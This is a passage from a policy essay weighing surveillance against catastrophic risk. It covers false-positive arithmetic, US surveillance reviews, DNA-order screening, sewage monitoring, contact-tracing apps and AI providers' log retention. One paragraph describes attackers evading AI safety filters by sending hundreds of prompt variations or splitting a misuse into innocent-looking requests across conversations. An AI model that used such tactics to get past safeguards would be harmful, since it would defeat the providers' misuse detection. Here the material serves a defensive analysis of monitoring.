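Another objection is that serious attacks take teams and time. Bostrom's answer depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a biological agent that kills billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He is right that needing a team doesn't remove the danger, but it does make the plot easier to find. If each of four recruits independently has a 20% chance of giving the plan away, through an informer or a careless message, there is a 59% chance that at least one will. Ordinary detective work yields a lot of information about such plots, but almost none about a person who works alone and tells nobody. The case for mass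 surveillance therefore depends more on whether AI lets one person replace the team than on how many people hate the world.

Defences may also improve. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that a technology's danger depends on what surrounds it. Fire is less threatening in a city with fire-resistant materials, building laws and a fire brigade, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on people's existing immunity. Bostrom agrees with advocates of defensive technology that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, but he worries about weapons for which defence stays much harder than attack or comes too late, as a vaccine would if it were still in the laboratory on the day of an attack.

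This exchange shows a difficulty with the argument's logic. Bostrom defines a Type 1 vulnerability as one where attackers make devastation extremely likely under present conditions, so ordinary defences have failed by definition. Anyone who accepts that such a technology exists is almost bound to accept something like very strong policing. The main disagreement is over whether such a technology is possible, and the evidence on that is thin.

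Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing. He thinks most technologists assume the friendly version without arguing for it. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies and the decisive experiment would be a disaster. Having avoided disaster so far is only weak reassurance. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, where fire is unknown. Its inhabitants would feel safe until they learned enough chemistry to light the sand. A spark and a little oxygen could then burn the whole surface, though he has not done the detailed calculations. The example shows that a civilisation could be vulnerable without knowing it, but not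 how likely that is on Earth.

The most practical objection concerns who would run the system. Bostrom says that if one release could kill billions of people, even a single state without adequate controls would be unacceptable, so policing has to come with effective global governance. He concedes that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Critics add that a government able to prevent catastrophe may still choose to use its powers against its opponents, and that states often fail to fix simple problems they already have the power to fix. Permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe, so anyone who counts only the loss of privacy leaves out the greater potential harm of surveillance.

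As a way out, Nielsen suggests "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency (NSA) seem to have done to individuals, considering how much they know. He also notes that most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight, so better designs may be easy to find. He has not designed such a system, and his view that these organizations have done little harm is only an impression, but his suggestion gives designers a clearer target than either total surveillance or none.

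### How many innocent people a search would flag

The calculations so far have assumed that the police can always tell a plot from innocent activity. Real screening systems make mistakes, and when plotters are very rare, most of the people a system flags will be innocent.

Suppose that an online service has a billion users, 100 of whom are plotting an attack. A screening system detects 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, which would be an impressively low error rate. It finds 90 plotters and flags about 100,000 innocent people. If the same system checked the 100,000 customers of a specialised laboratory supplier, ten of whom were plotters, it would find nine plotters and flag about ten innocent people.

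| | All users of a service | Customers at a chokepoint |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Plotters among them | 100 | 10 |
| Plotters flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 100,000 | about 10 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a plotter | about 0.09% | about 47% |

The system is equally accurate in both cases, so a flag multiplies the odds that somebody is a plotter by the same 9,000, which is the 90% detection rate divided by the 0.01% false-positive rate. Among all users, a flag raises the odds from about one in ten million to about one in 1,100. At the supplier, it raises them from about one in 10,000 to nearly even, which is the main argument for monitoring chokepoints.

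Investigators' workloads would differ just as much. At ten hours per person, checking the first list would take about a million hours, or more than 500 investigators working for a year. One investigator could finish the second list in about five weeks. Bostrom imagines that the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but only if terrified by the loss of a few cities. The billion-user search would flag more than 1,100 innocent people for every plotter, over eleven times as many.

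The harm done by a false alarm depends on what happens to the person flagged. A supplier might phone a customer to ask what an order is for, and a mistake would then take up a few minutes of an honest biologist's time. Bostrom mentions a similar possibility, in which people under weak suspicion lose access to dangerous equipment but keep their freedom. A second check would also reduce the number of false alarms. If investigators examined everyone on the first list with an independent test that clears 99% of innocent people and again catches 90% of plotters, they would be left with 81 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. Mass screening can therefore work better than it would with one test, but only if investigators look more closely at the lives of 100,000 people.

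The assumptions also favor mass screening in two ways. First, people use an online service every day, so they would be screened repeatedly. If each day brought an independent 0.01% chance of a mistake, about 3.6% of users, or 36 million people, would be flagged at least once in a year. Second, developers have very few real plots to learn from, so it is doubtful that a system could reach 90% detection with so few errors.

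Stopping 99.87% of attacks requires a system that misses almost nobody, but one that detects 90% of plotters already flags 100,000 innocent people. Developers can usually catch more plotters only by flagging more ambiguous behaviour. If that raised the false-positive rate to 0.1%, the system would flag a million people. With present methods, a system sensitive enough for Bostrom's worst case would overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

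Attackers may be able to avoid a chokepoint. The supplier screens only ten of the 100 plotters. If every attacker has to buy from a supplier that screens, the other 90 cannot proceed or will face the same check elsewhere. But the check protects very little if they can make the material at home or buy from a competitor that doesn't screen customers. Bostrom recommends starting with targeted measures like this, including background checks in some laboratories and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order. He warns that they would cover only some threats, and perhaps only for a time.

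### What American surveillance programmes have found

No country has tried Bostrom's Panopticon, but the United States has run both a bulk surveillance programme and a more targeted one, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has reviewed both. *Statement of David Medine* (2014), its chairman's testimony to Congress, describes the board as an independent agency within the executive branch that checks whether counterterrorism work respects privacy and civil liberties.

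In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later described how the NSA put them in a database that trained analysts could search for counterterrorism purposes. In January 2014 the board reported that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. It knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover a previously unknown plot. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report* reproduces these findings and the board's recommendation that the government end the programme.

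The board had seen classified briefings, so the finding is strong evidence about this programme, but it is weaker evidence about bulk surveillance in general. Call records contain much less than the video and sound from a freedom tag, and a programme that found nothing in its first years might still have found something rare later. But the false-positive arithmetic predicts this result when a programme collects a huge amount of innocent people's data and there are very few plots.

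The other programme operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The government selects individual foreigners abroad who are likely to have intelligence information, and compels communications companies to help collect their messages. This also collects messages that Americans send them, and the FBI can search part of the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant. In 2023 all five members of the board agreed that Congress should renew the programme because of its intelligence value, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. They also agreed that it needed major reforms, but only three backed the main report.

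That report criticised the searches on Americans much more harshly than the collection itself. The FBI ran 3.4 million of these searches in 2021, a figure the government later revised to 2.97 million, and officials improperly searched for people in connection with protests and civil unrest, as Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023) recounts. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on the programme, has collected the report's most critical passages. In them, the board says that it received "little justification" for the value of close to 5 million such searches and that the government could not identify one criminal prosecution that resulted from them. Prosecutions are an incomplete measure, since an intelligence agency may stop an attack without going to court, but the FBI also struggled to give examples of the searches' unique value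 in criminal investigations.

The number of searches then fell to 119,383 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023, according to The Record's *FBI searched Section 702 database half as much in 2023*. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) lists 7,413 searches for 2025, about one four-hundredth of the revised 2021 figure. Over these years the FBI introduced new controls, and in 2024 Congress made many of them law. Each search on an American now needs approval beforehand and is audited twice afterwards. In the first months under the new law, 98.5% of the searches complied with the rules.

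The 2026 report calls the programme "highly valuable" and says that searches on Americans helped avert threats to life and critical infrastructure. Most of the evidence for this is classified. If the programme has kept its value while the FBI runs so few searches, then most of the searches in 2021 probably contributed little to safety. But the report cautions that some of the fall may have come from paperwork, audit fatigue and officers' fear of punishment for a mistake, in which case the FBI may now be missing threats. Searches on politically sensitive subjects, such as journalists and religious or political groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025 while the total fell.

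The reviewers had less authority this time. The board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum, but by April 2026 it had one. Its staff wrote the report without a vote by a quorum of members, which is why Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) questioned its independence. The report appeared less than three weeks before the programme was due to expire. Its figures on searches come from government records and agree with the earlier trend, so they are fairly safe to use. Its judgement of the programme's value deserves less weight than the unanimous judgement of 2023.

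Comparing the two programmes suggests that targeted collection is more useful than bulk collection, but they also differ in what they collect. Section 702 gathers the contents of messages as well as records of them, and this alone could explain much of its greater value. Neither programme was built to find a lone biologist who writes to nobody abroad, so their record is better evidence about organised terrorism than about the attackers in Bostrom's argument.

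### What people stop reading

Surveillance can also do harm without flagging anyone, because people who think the state is watching may avoid lawful subjects. Researchers call this a chilling effect. Bostrom thinks people who believe everything is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". Snowden's disclosures offered a chance to measure the effect, because they suddenly changed what people knew about surveillance.

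In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the disclosures of June 2013, using data from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, and he chose them using keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had listed for monitoring social media. Views were about a fifth lower after the disclosures. Penney also fitted a trend to the earlier months and tested whether the later ones departed from it. He found a sudden drop in June 2013 and a lasting change in the trend. Groups of less sensitive articles showed no comparable drop.

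Page counts cannot show who stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, so interest in terrorism may have been unusually high just before the disclosures and would have declined anyway. The comparison articles help account for general changes in Wikipedia's traffic, but not for a change in public interest in terrorism. The surveillance had also been going on for years, so the study measures the effect of publicity. An openly announced system that filmed everyone would probably have a larger effect, though people might get used to it, as many have to street cameras.

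In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches. They asked people to rate how sensitive search terms were, then tracked searches for those terms in the United States and its 40 largest trading partners. Searches fell most for terms that people considered sensitive both personally and with respect to the government. A decline in American interest in terrorism cannot easily explain the result, because the data covered many countries and subjects. Part of the fall was in searches about health, which suggests that fear of counterterrorism surveillance kept some people from looking up their own illnesses.

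## Screening DNA orders and watching for outbreaks

Biologists who need a gene often order it online by sending a supplier the sequence, and the DNA arrives by post. Hardly anybody else places such orders, so screening them leaves most of the population alone. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still see synthesis, the step at which a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material, as the key chokepoint for stopping misuse. Watching for outbreaks, by contrast, has to cover whole populations because anybody can catch a disease.

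### What a supplier does with an order

A supplier first runs the sequence through software that compares it with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier has to read the whole sequence to make the DNA. If an outside company does the screening, it may be able to read the sequence too. This worries drug firms, because an unpublished sequence can be a valuable trade secret.

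*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that, under British guidance, suppliers also verify the customer's identity for every order. Customers are supposed to say in advance when an order contains a sequence of concern and show that they have a legitimate use for it. For some organisms, the supplier must also ask for proof that the customer can legally have them. Most customers therefore disclose only their identity, though a few have to describe their research.

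If the software flags an order, someone at the supplier checks it, perhaps by phoning the customer or asking the customer's university whether the project exists. The university may then learn that one of its staff is under suspicion, even if the order turns out to be legitimate. If nobody can explain the order, the supplier refuses it and tells the authorities.

Finally, the supplier keeps a record. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a guide from the American health department's preparedness office, recommends that everyone involved record transfers of sequences of concern. After an attack, investigators could use these records to trace the DNA to its source. But the records also show who works on dangerous organisms and where, information that a thief or a foreign intelligence service would want.

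| Step | What the supplier learns | Who else may learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence check | The full order | An outside screening company |
| Customer check | Name, employer and sometimes the purpose of the order | A company that verifies identities |
| Follow-up | Details of the research project | The customer's institution, then the police |
| Record | All of the above, for years | Auditors, investigators or anyone who steals the file |

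### How far screening is compulsory

Mehta and Hopkins recount that a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequate vetting. Screening still stayed largely voluntary for almost two decades afterwards. The bigger companies agreed on common checks through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In 2024 the US government told recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screened, but it mostly let suppliers certify themselves.

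On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules, which come into full force in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers (machines that print DNA inside a laboratory), only from certified suppliers. The synthesisers must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised. A certified supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The old framework's threshold was 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep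 records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that these records include suppliers' interactions with customers.

The most important change for privacy is in who reports suspicious orders. The 2024 framework asked suppliers to report them. Under the new policy, according to NTI, suppliers report the concerns they cannot resolve, but a screener that flags an order will also have to alert the FBI or another federal agency itself. The FBI could therefore hear about an order that a phone call would have cleared up. NIST has yet to standardise the timelines and procedures, and it could reduce this harm by giving suppliers a few days to dismiss false alarms before the screener has to report them.

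The penalties also give universities a reason to watch their own staff. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years over a violation, even if only one researcher made the mistake. According to a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects a huge amount of extra work for biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part.

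The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, and a duty to support methods for spotting suspicious patterns across orders without exposing customers' data. A House bill followed on 31 August and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI hopes Congress will merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term.

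Compulsory screening has unusually broad support. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it in June 2026, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Both groups stand to gain, because screening by DNA suppliers takes some pressure off AI companies to restrict their models, and a universal rule would stop careless suppliers from undercutting careful ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that big suppliers can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so regulation might entrench them.

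Britain's guidance of October 2024 remains voluntary. Under it, suppliers should keep customers' details, for an unspecified period, and ask customers to update them every 18 months. The European Union may end up with the strictest law of the three. In its *European Biotech Act* (2025), the European Commission proposes common rules, arguing that differing or missing national rules raise costs and weaken prevention. According to Mehta and Hopkins, the act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 16 June 2026, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own, according to EMJ's *Council Advances European Biotech Act Reforms*. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027.

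No binding standard applies worldwide. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that the scrutiny an order receives can depend more on the supplier and the country than on the order's risk. China has no national rules, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a 2024 international technical standard that countries are free to ignore. American rules may therefore matter most even in other countries. The United States buys 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers must comply with its rules to sell there, so Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

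Screening works only above a certain level of coverage, and half is too low. By 2030, Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% screened and 90% of those did it well, a buyer who picked a company at random would meet a working check 72% of the time. That would deter many people, but it is far from the near-perfect interception needed in Bostrom's worst case.

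Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. But then journalists and honest customers can't find out either, so they can't press lax suppliers to improve. The American policy gives up some of this secrecy. The health department will publish a list of certified suppliers, because grant recipients have to know where they may buy.

### Screening an order without reading it

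An outside screener normally has to see the customer's order, while a supplier that screens in-house has to hold the list of hazards. The order may contain trade secrets, and a detailed list of the most dangerous sequences could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free system from a non-profit foundation that Esvelt co-founded, is meant to protect both. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, and report running it on 67 million base pairs of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. In outline, it works like this:

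1. Software at the supplier cuts the order into short overlapping fragments and turns each one into a number.
2. The software scrambles each number with a random secret and sends the result to several independent key holders.
3. Each key holder applies its own share of a secret key and sends back the answer. The scrambled number tells it nothing about the DNA.
4. The supplier's software combines the answers and removes its own scrambling. This leaves a code that depends on the fragment and on the whole key, which no single key holder has.
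5. The software sends the code to a database of hazards, all encoded with the same key, and the database reports whether there is a match.

A toy version shows why the scrambling doesn't spoil the result. Every number in it is the remainder after division by 23. Suppose that a fragment becomes the number 3, the supplier's random secret is 5, and two key holders have the secrets 4 and 3. The supplier's software sends 3⁵, which is 243 and leaves 13. The first key holder returns 13⁴, which leaves 18, and the second returns 13³, which leaves 12. Multiplying 18 by 12 gives 216, which leaves 9. To remove the scrambling, the software raises 9 to the ninth power, which leaves 2. (It uses the ninth power because powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps, and 5 × 9 is one more than a multiple of 11.)

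The code, 2, is also the remainder left by 3⁷, and 7 is the sum of the two key holders' secrets. The software has applied a key of 7 to the fragment, although neither key holder revealed its secret or saw the number 3. A real system uses numbers so large that nobody can work backwards from the code to the secrets.

The design hides orders only from the screener. The supplier still reads the order and knows who placed it, and the database operator can see which supplier is asking, when, and roughly how much DNA is being checked. A match also reveals that somebody wants something on the list. If the law requires a screener to report flagged orders to the FBI, a screener that cannot read orders would presumably have to get the customer's name from the supplier, so the government could still learn who placed the order despite the cryptography.

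The system also requires trust in two groups, the key holders and the experts who write the list. The key holders must not pool their shares, because somebody with access to the database could then encode a well-known gene and check whether any supplier had asked about it. They must also limit the number of queries so that a dishonest supplier can't work out parts of the list by guessing. Outsiders can't read the list, so they can't tell whether the experts have included a harmless sequence, either by mistake or to monitor a competitor's research. An independent panel could check for this, but its members would then know the list too.

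### Specialised biological AI tools

Screening mostly compares orders with known hazards, and AI may make that comparison less reliable. Biological design tools are AI models that learn from biological data and help scientists design new proteins or other biological agents. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules based on lists could quickly become obsolete as these tools produce new sequences. Governments could restrict the tools, but such tools are difficult to control.

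Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, explain why these tools are hard to regulate. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost about $63 million, whereas training the protein-folding model RoseTTAFold would have cost about $10,000. RoseTTAFold took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ computing operations to train, about 1/270 of the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a biological model. A regulator that looked only for large training runs would miss it. Many of the developers are academics in different countries who publish their models openly so that others can check and build on them. Once a model is public, other people can remove its safeguards.

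Moulange and colleagues list 25 possible measures and prefer seven, including tests for dangerous capabilities, identity checks on users and the screening of DNA orders. Identity checks work only if the developer runs the tool on its own servers. A doctoral student who wants to predict how a protein folds would then have to prove who she is, and the developer could see what she is working on.

Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, object that a narrow focus on misuse obscures the benefits of biological AI tools. They want governments to invest in uses that markets neglect, such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases. They also propose central testing against common benchmarks, so that small laboratories don't have to invent their own safety tests. Such tests have limits, because fully judging a model's biological designs requires physically making them,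 which carries risks too.

NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A DNA supplier could use a watermark to recognize a design from a cooperating developer, but this would help only with tools whose developers adopt it. Governments have so far mostly planned to monitor risks. An advisory group under the EU proposal would track those posed by AI models in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports a similar American plan.

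For most of these tools, checking the physical DNA is better than licensing the tools themselves. It burdens a few people at one step, while licensing would burden a whole field and miss the copies already in circulation. A few unusually dangerous models may still justify restrictions, and the case for relying on DNA checks weakens if screeners don't learn to recognise unlisted hazards.

### Looking for outbreaks in sewage

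People with an infection often shed traces of the virus or bacterium into the sewer, some of them before they feel ill. A laboratory can test a sample from a treatment plant and learn that a disease is spreading among hundreds of thousands of people without identifying any of them. The usual test detects only one known pathogen. Broad genetic sequencing can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for, as an engineered one might be, because it reads whatever fragments are present, including human DNA.

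How much this reveals depends on how many people contributed to the sample. Tomofuji and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction of the personal information from human genome reads in gut metagenome sequencing data*, studied stool samples from 343 Japanese people, each sample from one person. From the stray human DNA, they identified the person's sex in 97% of the samples and could match 93% of the people to genetic profiles already on file. In sewage from a city of 500,000, each resident contributes on average only two millionths of the human DNA.

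Pooling protects privacy less when the group is small. Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that somebody who already has a person's genetic profile can tell whether that person contributed to a DNA mixture, even if their share is below 0.1%. Their laboratory mixtures were in much better condition than sewage, but 0.1% is an equal share among a thousand people, and a hall of residence or a prison may hold fewer. Even without human DNA, a sample from one building can lead quickly to individuals. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in the sewage of one student hall, tested the 311 people who lived and worked there, and discovered two cases without symptoms. This may well have prevented an outbreak, but the monitoring did not keep the infected people anonymous.

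Laboratories can also filter the data with software that compares each fragment with reference human genomes and discards those that match, ideally before anybody stores or shares the file. Some human fragments differ from the references and get through, so people whose ancestry is poorly represented in them lose more privacy. Deleting the human data barely weakens outbreak detection, since researchers can keep the remaining fragments and search them again when somebody discovers a new pathogen. The frozen sample, which is easy to overlook, still contains everyone's DNA, so a rule that covers only computer files leaves most of the privacy risk in place.

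Sewage also contains traces of drugs. European researchers have used them for years to estimate drug use in cities, and in 2018 *Nature* reported that police in the Chinese city of Zhongshan had used them to help catch a drug manufacturer. To keep disease monitoring from expanding into such uses, a health agency can set a minimum population for each sampling point, forbid police use and publish the list of substances it tests for. The minimum population is the strongest safeguard because it limits what a later government could learn even if it repealed the other two rules.

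### Contact-tracing apps in the COVID-19 pandemic

Testing sewage can show that a disease has arrived, but someone who sat next to an infected passenger needs a personal warning. In 2020 many countries built phone apps to give these warnings. The phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth when they were close together, and governments had to decide where to match the codes of infected people with those of their contacts.

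In a centralised system, an infected user's phone uploads the codes it has received, and a server run by the health authority identifies whom to warn. The authority can then see some of who met whom. In a decentralised system, the infected user's phone uploads only the keys to the codes it sent. Every other phone downloads those keys and checks them against the codes it has received, so it can warn its user without the authority learning who was warned.

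Singapore's experience shows the danger of the first kind. Its TraceTogether app let the health ministry identify an infected user's contacts, and the government had assured people that it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and they had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited such access to seven categories of serious crime. Function creep is hard to resist partly because people can sympathize with the reason for breaking the promise, such as investigating a murder.

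Britain first tried a centralised app, on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth in the background, and the app detected only about 4% of nearby iPhones, compared with 75% of Android phones. In June the government switched to the decentralised system that Apple and Google had built into their phones. The app for England and Wales came out on 24 September 2020.

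*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the app's first three months. About 16.5 million people used it regularly, or 28% of the population. It sent about 1.7 million warnings, 4.2 for each infected user who agreed to alert their contacts. About 6% of the people it warned later tested positive, similar to the rate among contacts human tracers found, so its warnings were about as well targeted as theirs.

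Wymant and colleagues estimated the cases averted in two ways. First, they used the number of warnings and the 6% rate to model how many further infections people prevented by staying at home. This gave 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000). They also compared neighbouring districts that had similar epidemics before the launch but different uptake afterwards, which gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000).

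Since 6% of 1.7 million is about 100,000, the model implies that the app averted nearly three cases for each warned person who tested positive. That is plausible when infections are growing, because preventing one infection also prevents those that would have followed from it. The model's estimate depends on an assumption about how many people obeyed the warning. The comparison of districts doesn't need that assumption, but people who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways, which would make the app look more effective than it was. The lower estimate is therefore safer to rely on, and it is still a substantial benefit from a system that did not give the government anyone's name.

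The evaluation didn't need names either. Each phone sent a daily summary that included the user's postcode district and whether the app had issued a warning, but no identifier. Wymant and colleagues could use these summaries to calculate uptake in each district and the share of warned users who later tested positive.

But health authorities could not phone the people the app had warned, check whether they were staying at home or find out what would help them to do so. They also could not combine the app's contacts with those from human tracers, or reconstruct which gatherings had spread the disease. In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update to the app that would have let infected users upload a list of the venues they had visited, because it broke the companies' privacy rules. That protected users from their government, but it also let two companies overrule an elected government on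 a matter of public health. England and Wales never ran a centralised app nationally, so the study cannot show whether the extra data would have saved more lives or whether distrust would have kept more people from installing such an app.

### Which tasks need names

Authorities need to identify people mainly when they have to do something about a particular person. Most of the work before that can use pooled samples, counts or encrypted comparisons.

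| Task | Does the authority need identified data? |
|---|---|
| Noticing a new outbreak | No, samples from large groups are enough |
| Measuring how fast it spreads in each area | No, counts are enough |
| Warning people who were near an infected person | No, phones can do the matching |
| Checking a DNA order for known hazards | No, though the supplier still reads the order |
| Deciding whether somebody may have hazardous DNA | Yes |
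| Helping a patient to isolate, or enforcing isolation | Yes |
| Finding out who carried out an attack | Yes, but only for people whom other evidence points to |

This suggests building systems that work without names by default and require a separate, recorded decision to reveal a name. Some protections, such as vaccines and hospital preparedness, need hardly any data about individuals. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, wants more money for both and calls DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many.

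The eight-year record of DNA orders is the hardest case. Nearly all of these orders are innocent, and deleting customers' names after a few months would protect the privacy of thousands of scientists. But a sequence that looks harmless in 2027 may turn out to be dangerous in 2030, and investigators would then want to know who bought it. As a compromise, suppliers could encrypt the names in unflagged orders and give the key to a court, which would release a name only if a later discovery pointed to that order. The American policy sets a minimum period for keeping records, and NIST could still consider this compromise as it writes the standards.

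## Monitoring what people ask AI models

Few people order synthetic DNA, but people bring almost everything to AI models, including contracts, medical symptoms, source code and family quarrels. A provider that searches these conversations for signs of an attack has to process the unrelated ones too. AI companies already run automatic filters on each request as it arrives. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether they also needed to store business customers' conversations, and who should hold them.

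### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models, including the widely available Claude Fable 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, all prompts to these models and all their replies stay on file for 30 days. The rule also applies to customers who use the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, although their data stays in that cloud.

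The dispute was about firms that had obtained an exemption. Nothing changed for most users, because Anthropic already kept consumers' chats and OpenAI by default logs business customers' requests for up to 30 days.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. If each variation had a 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time, and a filter that kept no record of earlier requests would not detect the series. Other misuse consists of requests that look innocent individually. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access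 or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask both questions too, so the wider context matters.

This is a good argument for storing something, because software can't compare today's request with last week's without some record of last week's. It doesn't justify choosing 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has never argued for that number. A patient attacker could spread the work over more than 30 days.

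Anthropic also restricts its own staff, who by default cannot read the stored conversations. If the automatic systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Such a log restrains reviewers only if somebody outside their team reads it, so it helps that eligible customers can get access records of their own. The system deletes conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic has not published its specific criteria for flagging, so customers can't tell in advance which conversations it will keep for longer.

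Many regulated firms accepted the security argument but still found the models difficult to use. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules about storage and audits. Many firms must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal papers, inside information or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers, however few, were outsiders under those rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have logged the questions.

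In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. It still called the rule "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests.

### Letting the customer hold the logs

OpenAI instead said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, that it would keep offering zero data retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations while they stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the conversations itself, encrypted under keys that only the customer holds. When the software raises an alert in either version, the customer receives it in full, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity.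 A customer who thinks an alert is mistaken can choose to show OpenAI the conversation.

On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a firm can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches them for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen passwords. The alerts go to the firm's own staff, who investigate, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything.

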